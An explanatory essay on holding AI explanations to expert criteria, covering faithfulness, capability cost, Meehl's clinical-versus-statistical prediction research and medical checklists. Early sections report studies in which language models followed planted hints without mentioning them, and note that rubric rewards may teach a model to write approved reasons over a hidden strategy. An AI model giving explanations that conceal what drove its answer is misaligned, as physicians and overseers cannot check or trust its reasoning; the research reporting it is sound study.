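# Constraining AI explanations to rules experts already use, and the capability it may cost

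## What it means to hold an AI's explanation to expert rules

Specialists in most fields accept certain features and rules as grounds for a judgment. A written list of these is the field's *expert criteria*. A hospital, regulator or developer can require an AI system to reach its answers by applying these criteria, or at least to explain its answers in terms of them. Specialists can then check the system against criteria they already know. But the requirement may also make the system less accurate, or result in familiar explanations that hide a strategy nobody has examined.

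Suppose a system reads a patient's first two hours of emergency records and correctly predicts that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next twelve hours. Two explanations are available for the prediction. One lists a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C), a fast heart rate and a positive result on the SIRS criteria, a standard score that requires at least two abnormal results among temperature, heart rate, breathing and white-cell count. The other describes a slow drift in the spacing of the patient's breaths, a pattern that appears in no guideline. A physician can check the fever and the score against the chart in a minute. The breathing pattern may be an artefact of the hospital's monitors or a real warning sign that medicine has not yet described, and the physician can't tell which from the explanation alone. The first explanation has a less obvious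 gap, since it doesn't show that the system used the fever at all.

### Four properties of an explained answer

Accuracy concerns only whether the answer is right, such as whether the patient developed sepsis as predicted. Plausibility is how coherent and convincing the explanation sounds to its reader. Faithfulness is how well the explanation describes what produced the answer. Expert alignment is how closely the explanation's claims match expert criteria, whether or not the answer is right. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for expert alignment, gives the example of two correct sepsis predictions, one explained by the patient's age of 37 and visible distress (low alignment) and the other by fever, heart rate and SIRS (high alignment).

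Faithfulness is the hardest of these to establish, and the evidence from medicine is not reassuring. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models got between 86% and 92% right and wrote out their reasoning. For each step of that reasoning, the researchers blanked out the matching material in the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In another test, they added a hint that named a wrong option, and the models picked that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

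Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar deletion test with six models and 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), but this difference probably should not be taken at face value, because a model with low confidence in its answer will change it after almost any edit, and an exam case often contains several clues that would each suffice. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, raise the problem of redundant clues about the test by Afolabi and colleagues. Deleting one step cannot distinguish a step that the model ignored from one that other material duplicates. This objection does not apply to the hint experiment, because the researchers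 planted the cause themselves and could see that the explanation left it out.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that measuring faithfulness directly would require researchers to read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process, which they cannot yet fully do. Emmons and colleagues instead score whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. They apply these scores only to hard tasks, because on an easy task the model may not need its written steps, and the text may be a rationalization after the fact.

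Expert alignment cannot fill this gap. According to Jiang and colleagues, a grader with a checklist can verify what an explanation states, but not why the model stated it. Covering most of the checklist also doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one benchmark they review, models covered more than two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists on average, but the best model's overall score for correct content was 33.4 out of 100.

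### Where the constraint can act

A designer can impose the expert criteria in four places, and the choice of place affects how much a physician can learn from an explanation that matches them.

The designer can limit the features the model may use. The sepsis system would then receive temperature, heart rate and the other listed items, but not the breathing pattern. This takes more work with images, because the raw inputs are pixels and no specialist reasons about single pixels. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) defines an expert feature as a group of low-level inputs that fits specialists' knowledge, such as the pixels that make up an organ, and finds that common extraction methods recover such groups poorly. A concept bottleneck model builds the limit into its structure by first predicting named human concepts and then computing its answer from those concepts alone.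 A model limited in these ways may lose whatever the excluded information would have added, but the physician knows that the breathing pattern did not drive the answer, unless some listed feature carries it indirectly.

The designer can also keep a feature but fix the direction of its effect. For example, predicted sepsis risk might be allowed to rise, but never fall, as lactate (a blood marker of tissue short of oxygen) increases. This can make the model less capable where the expected direction is wrong or where no single direction holds. Temperature has no single direction because the SIRS criteria treat both readings above 38°C and readings below 36°C as abnormal, so a rule that risk always rises with temperature would contradict the experts' own score.

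Developers usually apply expert rules to language models during training. They reward reasoning that meets the expert criteria, typically by having a judge, often another model, score it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. This reward shifts what the model tends to do without blocking any input, and it can do so in two ways. The model may give up a better strategy because the approved one scores higher, which reduces accuracy. Or it may keep the better strategy and learn to write approved reasons alongside it, which preserves accuracy but leaves the physician unable to check the reasoning behind the answer.

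Finally, developers can constrain only the explanation that the system writes after it has its answer. This cannot make the answer less accurate, because the answer is already set, but it can conceal how the system reached that answer.

Earlier work on prior knowledge in machine learning used a similar division. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods by whether the knowledge enters through the training data, the set of candidate models, the learning algorithm or the finished model. According to *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), designers working with the finished model use existing knowledge to compare, benchmark and post-process its output. An explanation written afterwards fits this scheme badly because it changes only what the reader sees, not the output.

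### Capability cost

The *capability cost* of a constraint is the best performance a system can reach without it minus the best it can reach with it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) formalizes this without having to define interpretability. Let H be the set of models a designer would consider, H_I the subset somebody judges acceptable, and R* the lowest error rate any model in a set can achieve. The capability cost is then R*(H_I) − R*(H), which is never negative because every model in H_I is also in H. The argument requires only that the judgment of what is acceptable not depend on the training data, and a list of expert criteria drawn up beforehand meets that condition.

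An invented example shows how restricting a model to the same expert list can greatly reduce its capability or not reduce it at all. Sign A is on the list and sign B is not. Each sign occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, so the four possible combinations are equally common.

| Signs present | Risk of illness if B changes the decision | Risk of illness if B only refines the estimate |
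|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, the average risk is 0.6 among patients with sign A and 0.2 among those without it. A model given only A does best to predict illness whenever A is present. It is right for 60% of the half with A and 80% of the half without it, or 70% overall. A model given both signs does best to predict illness only when both are present. It is right for 90% of patients with both signs or neither, and 70% of those with just one, or 80% overall. Using only A therefore loses 10 percentage points of accuracy, all from patients with A alone, because the first model predicts illness for them although most are well.

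In the right-hand column, restricting the model to A does not reduce its accuracy. With A alone, the average risks are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model is right 75% of the time. Adding B doesn't change the best prediction for any patient, so accuracy stays at 75%. The risk estimates are still coarser without B, so whether the constraint does any harm depends on what people use the output for. A ward that admits patients above 80% risk would admit those with both signs if it used the full model, but nobody if it used the restricted model, which never gives an estimate above 75%.

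The middle column also shows that constraining only the explanation can hide a factor the model used. If the model uses both signs but can mention only A, it predicts illness for a patient with both, and the explanation is that A is present. A doctor will reasonably conclude that A is enough to predict illness, although 70% of patients with A alone are well. The doctor has reason to suspect a missing factor only after comparing this patient with one who has A but not B and received the opposite prediction.

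*The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) proves that a rule about the direction of a feature's effect never reduces performance by more than dropping the feature would. A model that ignores the feature satisfies any such rule, because its prediction never moves the wrong way as the feature changes. The best model under the rule must therefore perform at least as well as the best model without the feature. For example, suppose specialists wrongly believe that B protects against the illness and forbid the predicted risk to rise with B. In the middle column, the best remaining option is to ignore B, which loses 10 points, the maximum the proof allows. A rule that risk must never fall with B would have caused no loss.

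### Why a restricted model can still do better

The definition compares the best possible models, which nobody can train in practice because real models learn from limited samples. Dziugaite and colleagues split a real model's error into two parts: the error of the best model in the permitted set, and the extra error from failing to find that model with the available data. A constraint can raise the first part but not lower it. It often lowers the second, because a restricted model has less to estimate.

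Suppose the designer has records of twenty patients, five for each row of the table, and a model predicts illness for a group when most of its recorded patients were ill, with a coin toss for ties. A model that uses both signs has to judge each row from five patients. In the right-hand column, the risk with A only is 0.6, so most of the five patients in that row will be healthy in 32% of samples, and the model will then predict wrongly. A model restricted to A pools the ten patients who have A, and most of them are ill in 94% of samples. Averaged over all possible samples, the restricted model is right for 73.1% of new patients and the full model for 71.5%. With the risks in the middle column, the full model is still better with only twenty records. It is right for 76.4% of new patients, while the restricted model can reach at most 70% because ignoring B loses too much information.

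Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found a similar pattern in real data. They surveyed five clinicians about ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment and chose nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which higher values should only lower predicted survival. They trained models with and without these constraints on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, 300 times at each size. The constrained models performed better with 100 or 200 patients, but the two kinds performed alike with larger samples. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge harmed performance. The benefit therefore depended on the constraints being true as well as restrictive, and the true ones were well-established relationships in a single disease.

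Restricting the form of a rule can make a good one harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies when all the signs in at least one of three sets are present. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can reliably find a good rule of that form. A fast algorithm exists if the designer accepts a much longer rule that is harder to read.

Measured losses in performance therefore need careful interpretation. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) takes a sensible approach to the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It measures the drop in accuracy when the same small language model is trained on readable graphs extracted from the text instead of the plain text, with the rest of the training kept as equal as possible. In the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, *When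 Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports that a system that settled 93.5% of organs by interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than a black-box model's. About two-thirds of the excess came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one of the system's two rule-based models certified. The rules came from models fitted to data, so the 9.1% reflects the effect of requiring readable rules more than the effect of requiring agreement with experts.

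How much a constraint lowers performance also depends on the model's other inputs. Kriuk forced a model of wildfire severity to respect the expected directions of weather effects. This lowered its score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.047 when the inputs included the fires' coordinates and by 0.347 when they didn't. With the coordinates, the model used location as a proxy for weather, so it hardly relied on the weather features and constraining them had little effect.

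## Expert judgment compared with statistical formulas

Predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis requires choosing which signs to look at and combining them into an answer. Expert criteria can constrain an AI system at either step, by listing the signs it may use or by prescribing how much each one counts. Whether the prescribed weights are worth following depends on how well experts combine signs. The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed early studies of this question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954).

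Meehl asked whether a person or a formula predicts better from the same information. In *clinical prediction*, a person combines the information by judgment. In *actuarial prediction*, also called statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines it. The terms describe only how the information is combined, so a formula can include a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks, and a clinician can work entirely from laboratory results.

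### Conditions for a fair comparison

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate Meehl's two main conditions for comparing a person with a formula. Both must have exactly the same data. Researchers must also test the formula on cases they did not use to build it, or fix its weights in advance, because weights fitted to a sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

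Many studies broke the first condition by giving the clinician more data than the formula. This matters only if the clinician does better, because the extra data, rather than better judgment, may then explain the result. For example, in a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score based on physiology and chronic illness. But the specialist had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version of the score, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

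The result is easier to interpret if the formula does better despite having less data. In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prison inmates before the parole board decided on their release, and the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released inmates failed on parole within a year. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail, with no correlation above 0.06 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The interviewers had access to records such as the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules, but a formula using these three factors reached 0.22, which is still low. The study could follow only released inmates, so it can't show whether the interviewers were right about the 15% whom the board kept in prison.

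Meehl's book reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. According to the passages in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate in all but one of them. In a study of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota, a clerk predicted grades by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers as well as further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions and the clerk's did not differ significantly in accuracy. Meehl thought it was too early to draw a sweeping conclusion, because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis.

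### Goldberg's rule

The most thoroughly studied comparison uses the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on 11 commonly used scales. Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from the scores of 861 psychiatric patients how likely each patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality, as in schizophrenia) rather than neurotic (suffering from anxiety or similar complaints, but in touch with reality). He chose this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns across the scales that a simple sum of the scores would miss.

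Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared the psychologists with a sum that he had derived earlier:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures how far people present themselves as implausibly virtuous. The other scales measure paranoia (Pa), schizophrenia (Sc), hysteria (Hy) and psychasthenia (Pt), an old term for obsessive worry. Each scale has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the general population. A total of 45 or more indicates psychosis, and a lower total indicates neurosis.

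Suppose an invented patient scores 50 on L, 70 on Pa, 80 on Sc, 65 on Hy and 75 on Pt. The first three add up to 200 and the last two to 140. The difference is 60, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic. If the patient had scored 80 on Hy and 85 on Pt, the difference would be 35 and the rule would classify the patient as neurotic, even though the schizophrenia score (Sc) would be just as high.

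In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported a hit rate of 70% for the rule, 62% for the average psychologist and 67% for the best psychologist. In Goldberg's analysis, the correlation with the diagnosis was 0.44 for the rule, 0.28 for the average psychologist and 0.39 for the best.

These diagnoses are an imperfect standard of truth. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, notes that the hospital staff had the MMPI results when they diagnosed some of the patients, which could make any prediction from the MMPI look better than it is. But this does not explain the rule's advantage, because the rule also did better in the three samples, 300 patients in all, where the staff had no MMPI results. Its correlations there were 0.45, 0.46 and 0.27, compared with 0.16, 0.15 and 0.20 for the average psychologist. Egger, Delsing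 and De Mey (2003), in *Differential diagnosis using the MMPI-2*, also found support for the rule on a revised version of the test, in patients with depressive, psychotic or bipolar disorder.

### The wider evidence

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the analysis most favourable to formulas, the formula was substantially more accurate in about 64 studies, the clinician in 8, and the two were nearly tied in 64. Formulas kept their advantage however experienced the clinicians were. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview.

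Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years, with 92 comparisons. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, formulas were 13% more accurate. Palo Alto University's summary of both meta-analyses gives the advantage as 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behaviour.

Formulas have a more mixed record in medical diagnosis. In the few direct comparisons between diagnostic rules and doctors' judgment, the rules were rarely better. The two often used different thresholds for a positive diagnosis, so one missed fewer cases and the other ruled out more healthy people. The results in psychology therefore don't justify assuming that any given formula for sepsis will predict better than an emergency physician.

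### Good cues, poorly combined

Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, separates choosing the cues from combining them. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, rated them on nine features they considered relevant to severity, and gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A statistical formula that combined the nine feature ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had therefore seen useful information in the slides that their overall ratings did not reflect.

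Meehl described a similar case in 1954. Skilled readers of interview records rated several fairly complex factors, and a crude index made from these ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and didn't agree with one another.

Experts may combine cues badly because they give them the wrong weights or because they apply good weights inconsistently. To find out which, researchers replace the expert with a formula that imitates the expert, an approach that goes back to Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). They collect the expert's judgments on many cases and, without using the actual outcomes, find the weights that best reproduce those judgments from the cues. The resulting formula has roughly the expert's weights but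 always gives the same answer to the same case.

Goldberg built such a model for each of the 29 psychologists, and 86% of the models predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist they imitated. When he built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of them still did better than the psychologist. The average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31.

The *lens model equation* breaks this result down. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond took the lens model from his teacher Egon Brunswik, applied it to clinical judgment and introduced the equation. The judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, as if through a lens, and the equation relates the judge's accuracy to how the cues relate to the outcome on one side and to the judgment on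 the other:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

A linear formula, in the table below, is one that multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results.

| Term | Meaning | Average for the 29 psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes | 0.28 |
| R_e | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues | 0.46 |
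| R_s | How well the best linear formula reproduces the judge's predictions from the cues | 0.77 |
| G | The correlation between the predictions of these two formulas | 0.68 |
| C | The correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The first product, 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, is the accuracy that comes from weighing and adding the cues. The second, about 0.05, is the accuracy that comes from anything else valid in the judgment, such as a real pattern across several scales. They add up to 0.29, which differs slightly from the measured 0.28 because the terms are averages.

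A model of the judge is perfectly predictable from the cues, so R_s becomes 1, the second product disappears and the accuracy is G · R_e, or 0.31. Compared with the judge, the model gains 0.07 by being consistent and loses 0.05 by leaving out the judge's valid patterns. The psychologists' choice of weights causes a larger loss. The best weights would give a correlation of 0.46, which is 0.15 higher than the psychologists' own weights achieve even when applied with perfect consistency.

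Averaging experts' judgments also reduces inconsistency. The mean judgment of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical model, and replacing that mean with a model of it did not improve accuracy further. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case, which is expensive.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the experts' weights contributed anything. He and Bernard Corrigan kept the direction of each cue, so that better test scores still predicted better grades, but drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per data set. They also put the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome.

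| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

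Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, or better, and equal weights did better than both in every row. So apart from choosing the cues, the experts mostly contributed knowledge of whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Once those directions are right, the sizes of the weights often matter little, because different weights produce similar rankings. Even for two unrelated cues X and Y, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

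Equal weights did better than fitted weights for the students because the samples were small, with 90 students in the study of grades and 111 in the study of faculty ratings. With 861 patients, fitted weights were clearly best. Dawes estimates that fitted weights may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. In the earlier twenty-patient example, the restricted model likewise did better because it had less to estimate.

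The psychiatric data also show that equal weighting still requires a good choice of cues. Equal weights on all 11 scales gave a correlation of 0.34, while Goldberg's rule, which gives equal weights to only five, reached 0.44. One of the five, Pt, has almost no correlation with psychosis by itself (Ganzach reports −0.03), so screening the scales one at a time would have excluded it. But patients with high Pt scores usually have high Sc scores too, so subtracting Pt removes the part of Sc that the two scales share. By calculation from Ganzach's figures, Sc alone correlates 0.19 with psychosis and Sc minus Pt correlates 0.32.

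The main published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges comes from banking. Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while linear models of the officers classified 72% correctly. But many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before building the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Dawes adds that 80% of the firms could be classified correctly from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone.

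### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The broken leg should override the equation's prediction, but it is so rare that a formula fitted to past evenings would have no weight for it. It seems to follow that a person who can notice such facts should make the final decision.

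People who can overrule a formula tend to do so too often. Meehl's review includes a study by Melton in which fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen right after interviewing them. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction and could depart from it tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was borderline significant. Access to the formula did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

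Dawes and colleagues describe two further tests. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for reading MMPI profiles, and their judgments were still less valid than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following the rule.

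This evidence bears only partly on Meehl's example. An MMPI profile contains nothing but scores, so the psychologists could not have come across a decisive outside fact. Melton's counsellors could have learned one in the interview, so their result is more relevant, but it is statistically weak. Business forecasting offers some evidence in favour of expert judgment. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) recommended weighting the model and the manager equally, in a setting where the managers had information that the models lacked.

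Dawes tested whether exceptions to a formula were justified when the University of Oregon introduced one to screen applicants to its graduate programme in psychology. He told his colleagues on the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed the screening, but he also sent them everyone below the cut-off who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants above the cut-off had comparable strengths. By the committee's own ratings, then, these strengths did not justify overriding the formula. The test could not show whether any of the rejected applicants would have done well.

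Dawes and colleagues recommend improving the formula instead of overruling it. If clinicians think the formula misses something, researchers can record that observation for every patient, add it to the formula and check against the outcomes whether it improves the predictions. This works for an impression that recurs, such as a sense that a patient is holding something back, but not for a fact that turns up once in ten thousand cases. An override makes most sense for facts like the broken leg, which anyone can verify and which nearly settle the outcome alone; neither is true of a feeling that a patient is different.

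### Expert cues without expert weights

In most of these comparisons, the formula used cues that experts had chosen. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an online notebook on this literature, describes the usual design, in which researchers ask experts which cues they use and then fit a model to those cues. The expert and the formula differ only in how they combine the cues. The results are therefore good evidence that a system limited to expert cues can predict better than the experts do. They also give a reason not to hold such a system to the experts' weights, since doing so in the psychiatric data would lower the correlation from 0.46 to 0.31.

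A design of this kind cannot measure what a system loses when it may use only the signs that experts have listed. The best linear formula for the MMPI accounts for about 21% of the variation in the diagnoses (0.46 squared). The rest could come from chance, mistaken diagnoses, information the test does not collect, or patterns a linear formula cannot express. Dawes and colleagues argue that chance limits most predictions about people's lives, since a parolee's future may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first days out of prison. That argument is weaker for a twelve-hour forecast of sepsis, where an unlisted sign in the monitor data might improve the prediction more.

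Ganzach did find a nonlinear pattern in the MMPI data. Among the scales related to psychosis, one very high score and one low score indicate psychosis more strongly than two moderate scores with the same average. This makes sense because the hospitals diagnosed psychosis if a patient had even one strong psychotic symptom. Ganzach added this pattern and a matching one for the neurotic scales to Goldberg's five scales. The correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

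He found the patterns by studying where the psychologists' judgments departed from a linear formula. Goldberg had earlier tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI. Only one was significantly related to what the linear formula missed, which is no more than chance would produce. The psychologists were therefore making some use of valid patterns that the field's usual rules did not capture. A list of expert criteria compiled from those rules would have included dozens that added nothing and omitted the two patterns that helped.

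## Medical checklists and what they improve

Medical checklists seem like natural rules to impose on an AI system because doctors already work from these short written lists of expert criteria. Doctors use the word "checklist" for three different tools. A procedural checklist reminds a team to carry out agreed steps, such as counting the sponges before a patient leaves the operating room. A diagnostic checklist reminds a doctor of illnesses to consider before settling on one. A *predictive checklist* is a scoring rule that gives a positive result when a patient meets at least a set number of yes-or-no items. For example, the SIRS criteria require two abnormal results out of four. The best-known evidence that checklists save lives comes from procedural ones.

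### Central lines and operating rooms

A central line is a tube that ends in or near the heart, and bacteria that enter along it can infect the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports infection rates in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, as staff adopted five recommended practices: washing their hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero.

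The checklist was only one part of this programme. Hospitals also trained staff, put the supplies together on a cart, stopped doctors who skipped a step (except in emergencies), discussed removing lines on daily rounds, and reported infection rates back to the teams. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part. Some of the improvement may have come from better supplies. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it in their central-line carts. The study had no randomized comparison group, because every unit wanted to join the programme and choose its own starting date.

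Early publicity presented the Michigan result as proof of the power of checklists. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011), which Pronovost co-wrote, put more weight on social factors, including the use of infection data to discipline units. A later English programme with the same aim covered more than 200 intensive care units. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues) discusses the possibility that infections fell no faster under the programme than they were already falling.

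Surgery has produced a similar dispute. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO) in eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team stops three times to confirm items aloud: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the marked site of the operation, antibiotics within the previous hour, and everyone's name and role. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

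It isn't clear how the list achieved this. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. If the additional 22.5% of patients had the average 11% risk of complications and receiving all six steps removed that risk entirely, complications would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points, but they fell by 4. The rest of the drop must have come from patients who received more steps without reaching all six, from unmeasured items such as the team briefing, or from something other than the list.

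Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of surgical checklists across a whole province. They compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that includes a modest benefit but not the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study.

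Several differences could explain the gap. Ontario's patients had less to gain, since their risk of death was already half that of the WHO patients, and 61% of them went home the same day. The province required no formal team training. Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), which covers the study and an accompanying editorial, questions such figures. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed a mandatory list for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a fully completed list, but the comparison is weak because those patients probably differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. Urbach and colleagues also suggest that the earlier studies overstated the benefit, because staff may work more carefully when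 they know researchers are watching and journals publish successes more readily than failures.

A randomized trial gives better evidence that the list itself can help. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced it to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% before the list to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts of it, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. Across all operations after the list was introduced, the drop was 7.5 points. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. With only five groups to randomize, the mix of patients also shifted, and orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% of the total. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a reduction in complications.

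Reviews of the wider literature have not settled whether surgical checklists improve patient outcomes. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. They found about a quarter fewer deaths and 27% to 44% fewer complications with the list, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in all three meta-analyses as critically low. A review of 25 studies, summarized by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, found fewer complications in poorer settings but no apparent benefit in developed countries. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, of which only 38% described how teams completed the list. Among those, the list was more clearly linked to better communication and safety culture than to fewer complications or deaths. Most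 plausibly, a procedural checklist helps where teams often skip useful steps and the list gets them to do those steps. Requiring hospitals to report that they use a checklist does not ensure either condition.

### Preventing omissions and making predictions

None of this evidence shows that the items on a procedural checklist predict which patients will do badly. Experts put a step on such a list because skipping it is dangerous and the team can prevent the omission. If nurses complete the sponge count in every operation, that item has the same value for every patient and cannot help predict complications. It still belongs on the list because a sponge left inside a patient can cause serious harm.

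Checklists may also leave out strong predictors because a team can't act on them. Before Ontario hospitals introduced surgical checklists, the adjusted risk of death was 4.5% for emergency operations, compared with 0.7% overall. Urgency is therefore a strong predictor of death, but a team can't make an emergency operation elective by ticking a box. An AI system that had to predict deaths from the checklist items alone would lose this information, even if the checklist was excellent for its intended purpose.

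The same problem arises when developers take criteria for an AI system from a checklist that experts wrote to prevent omissions. An explanation can then cover every item without giving the best grounds for the prediction.

Diagnostic checklists also guard against omissions, in this case diagnoses a doctor fails to consider. For chest pain, such a list might name a heart attack, a tear in the aorta, a clot in the lungs and a collapsed lung. It can remind a doctor to consider an aortic tear, but it doesn't indicate how likely one is in this patient. The results from surgery don't carry over easily, because a nurse can check that a patient has received an antibiotic, but not that a doctor seriously considered a clot before ticking the box. A doctor who does consider every item may also order scans for many patients who have only strained a muscle, so a fair trial has to count unnecessary tests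 as well as correct diagnoses. It also needs cases in which the right diagnosis is not on the list, because otherwise the list gives away part of the answer.

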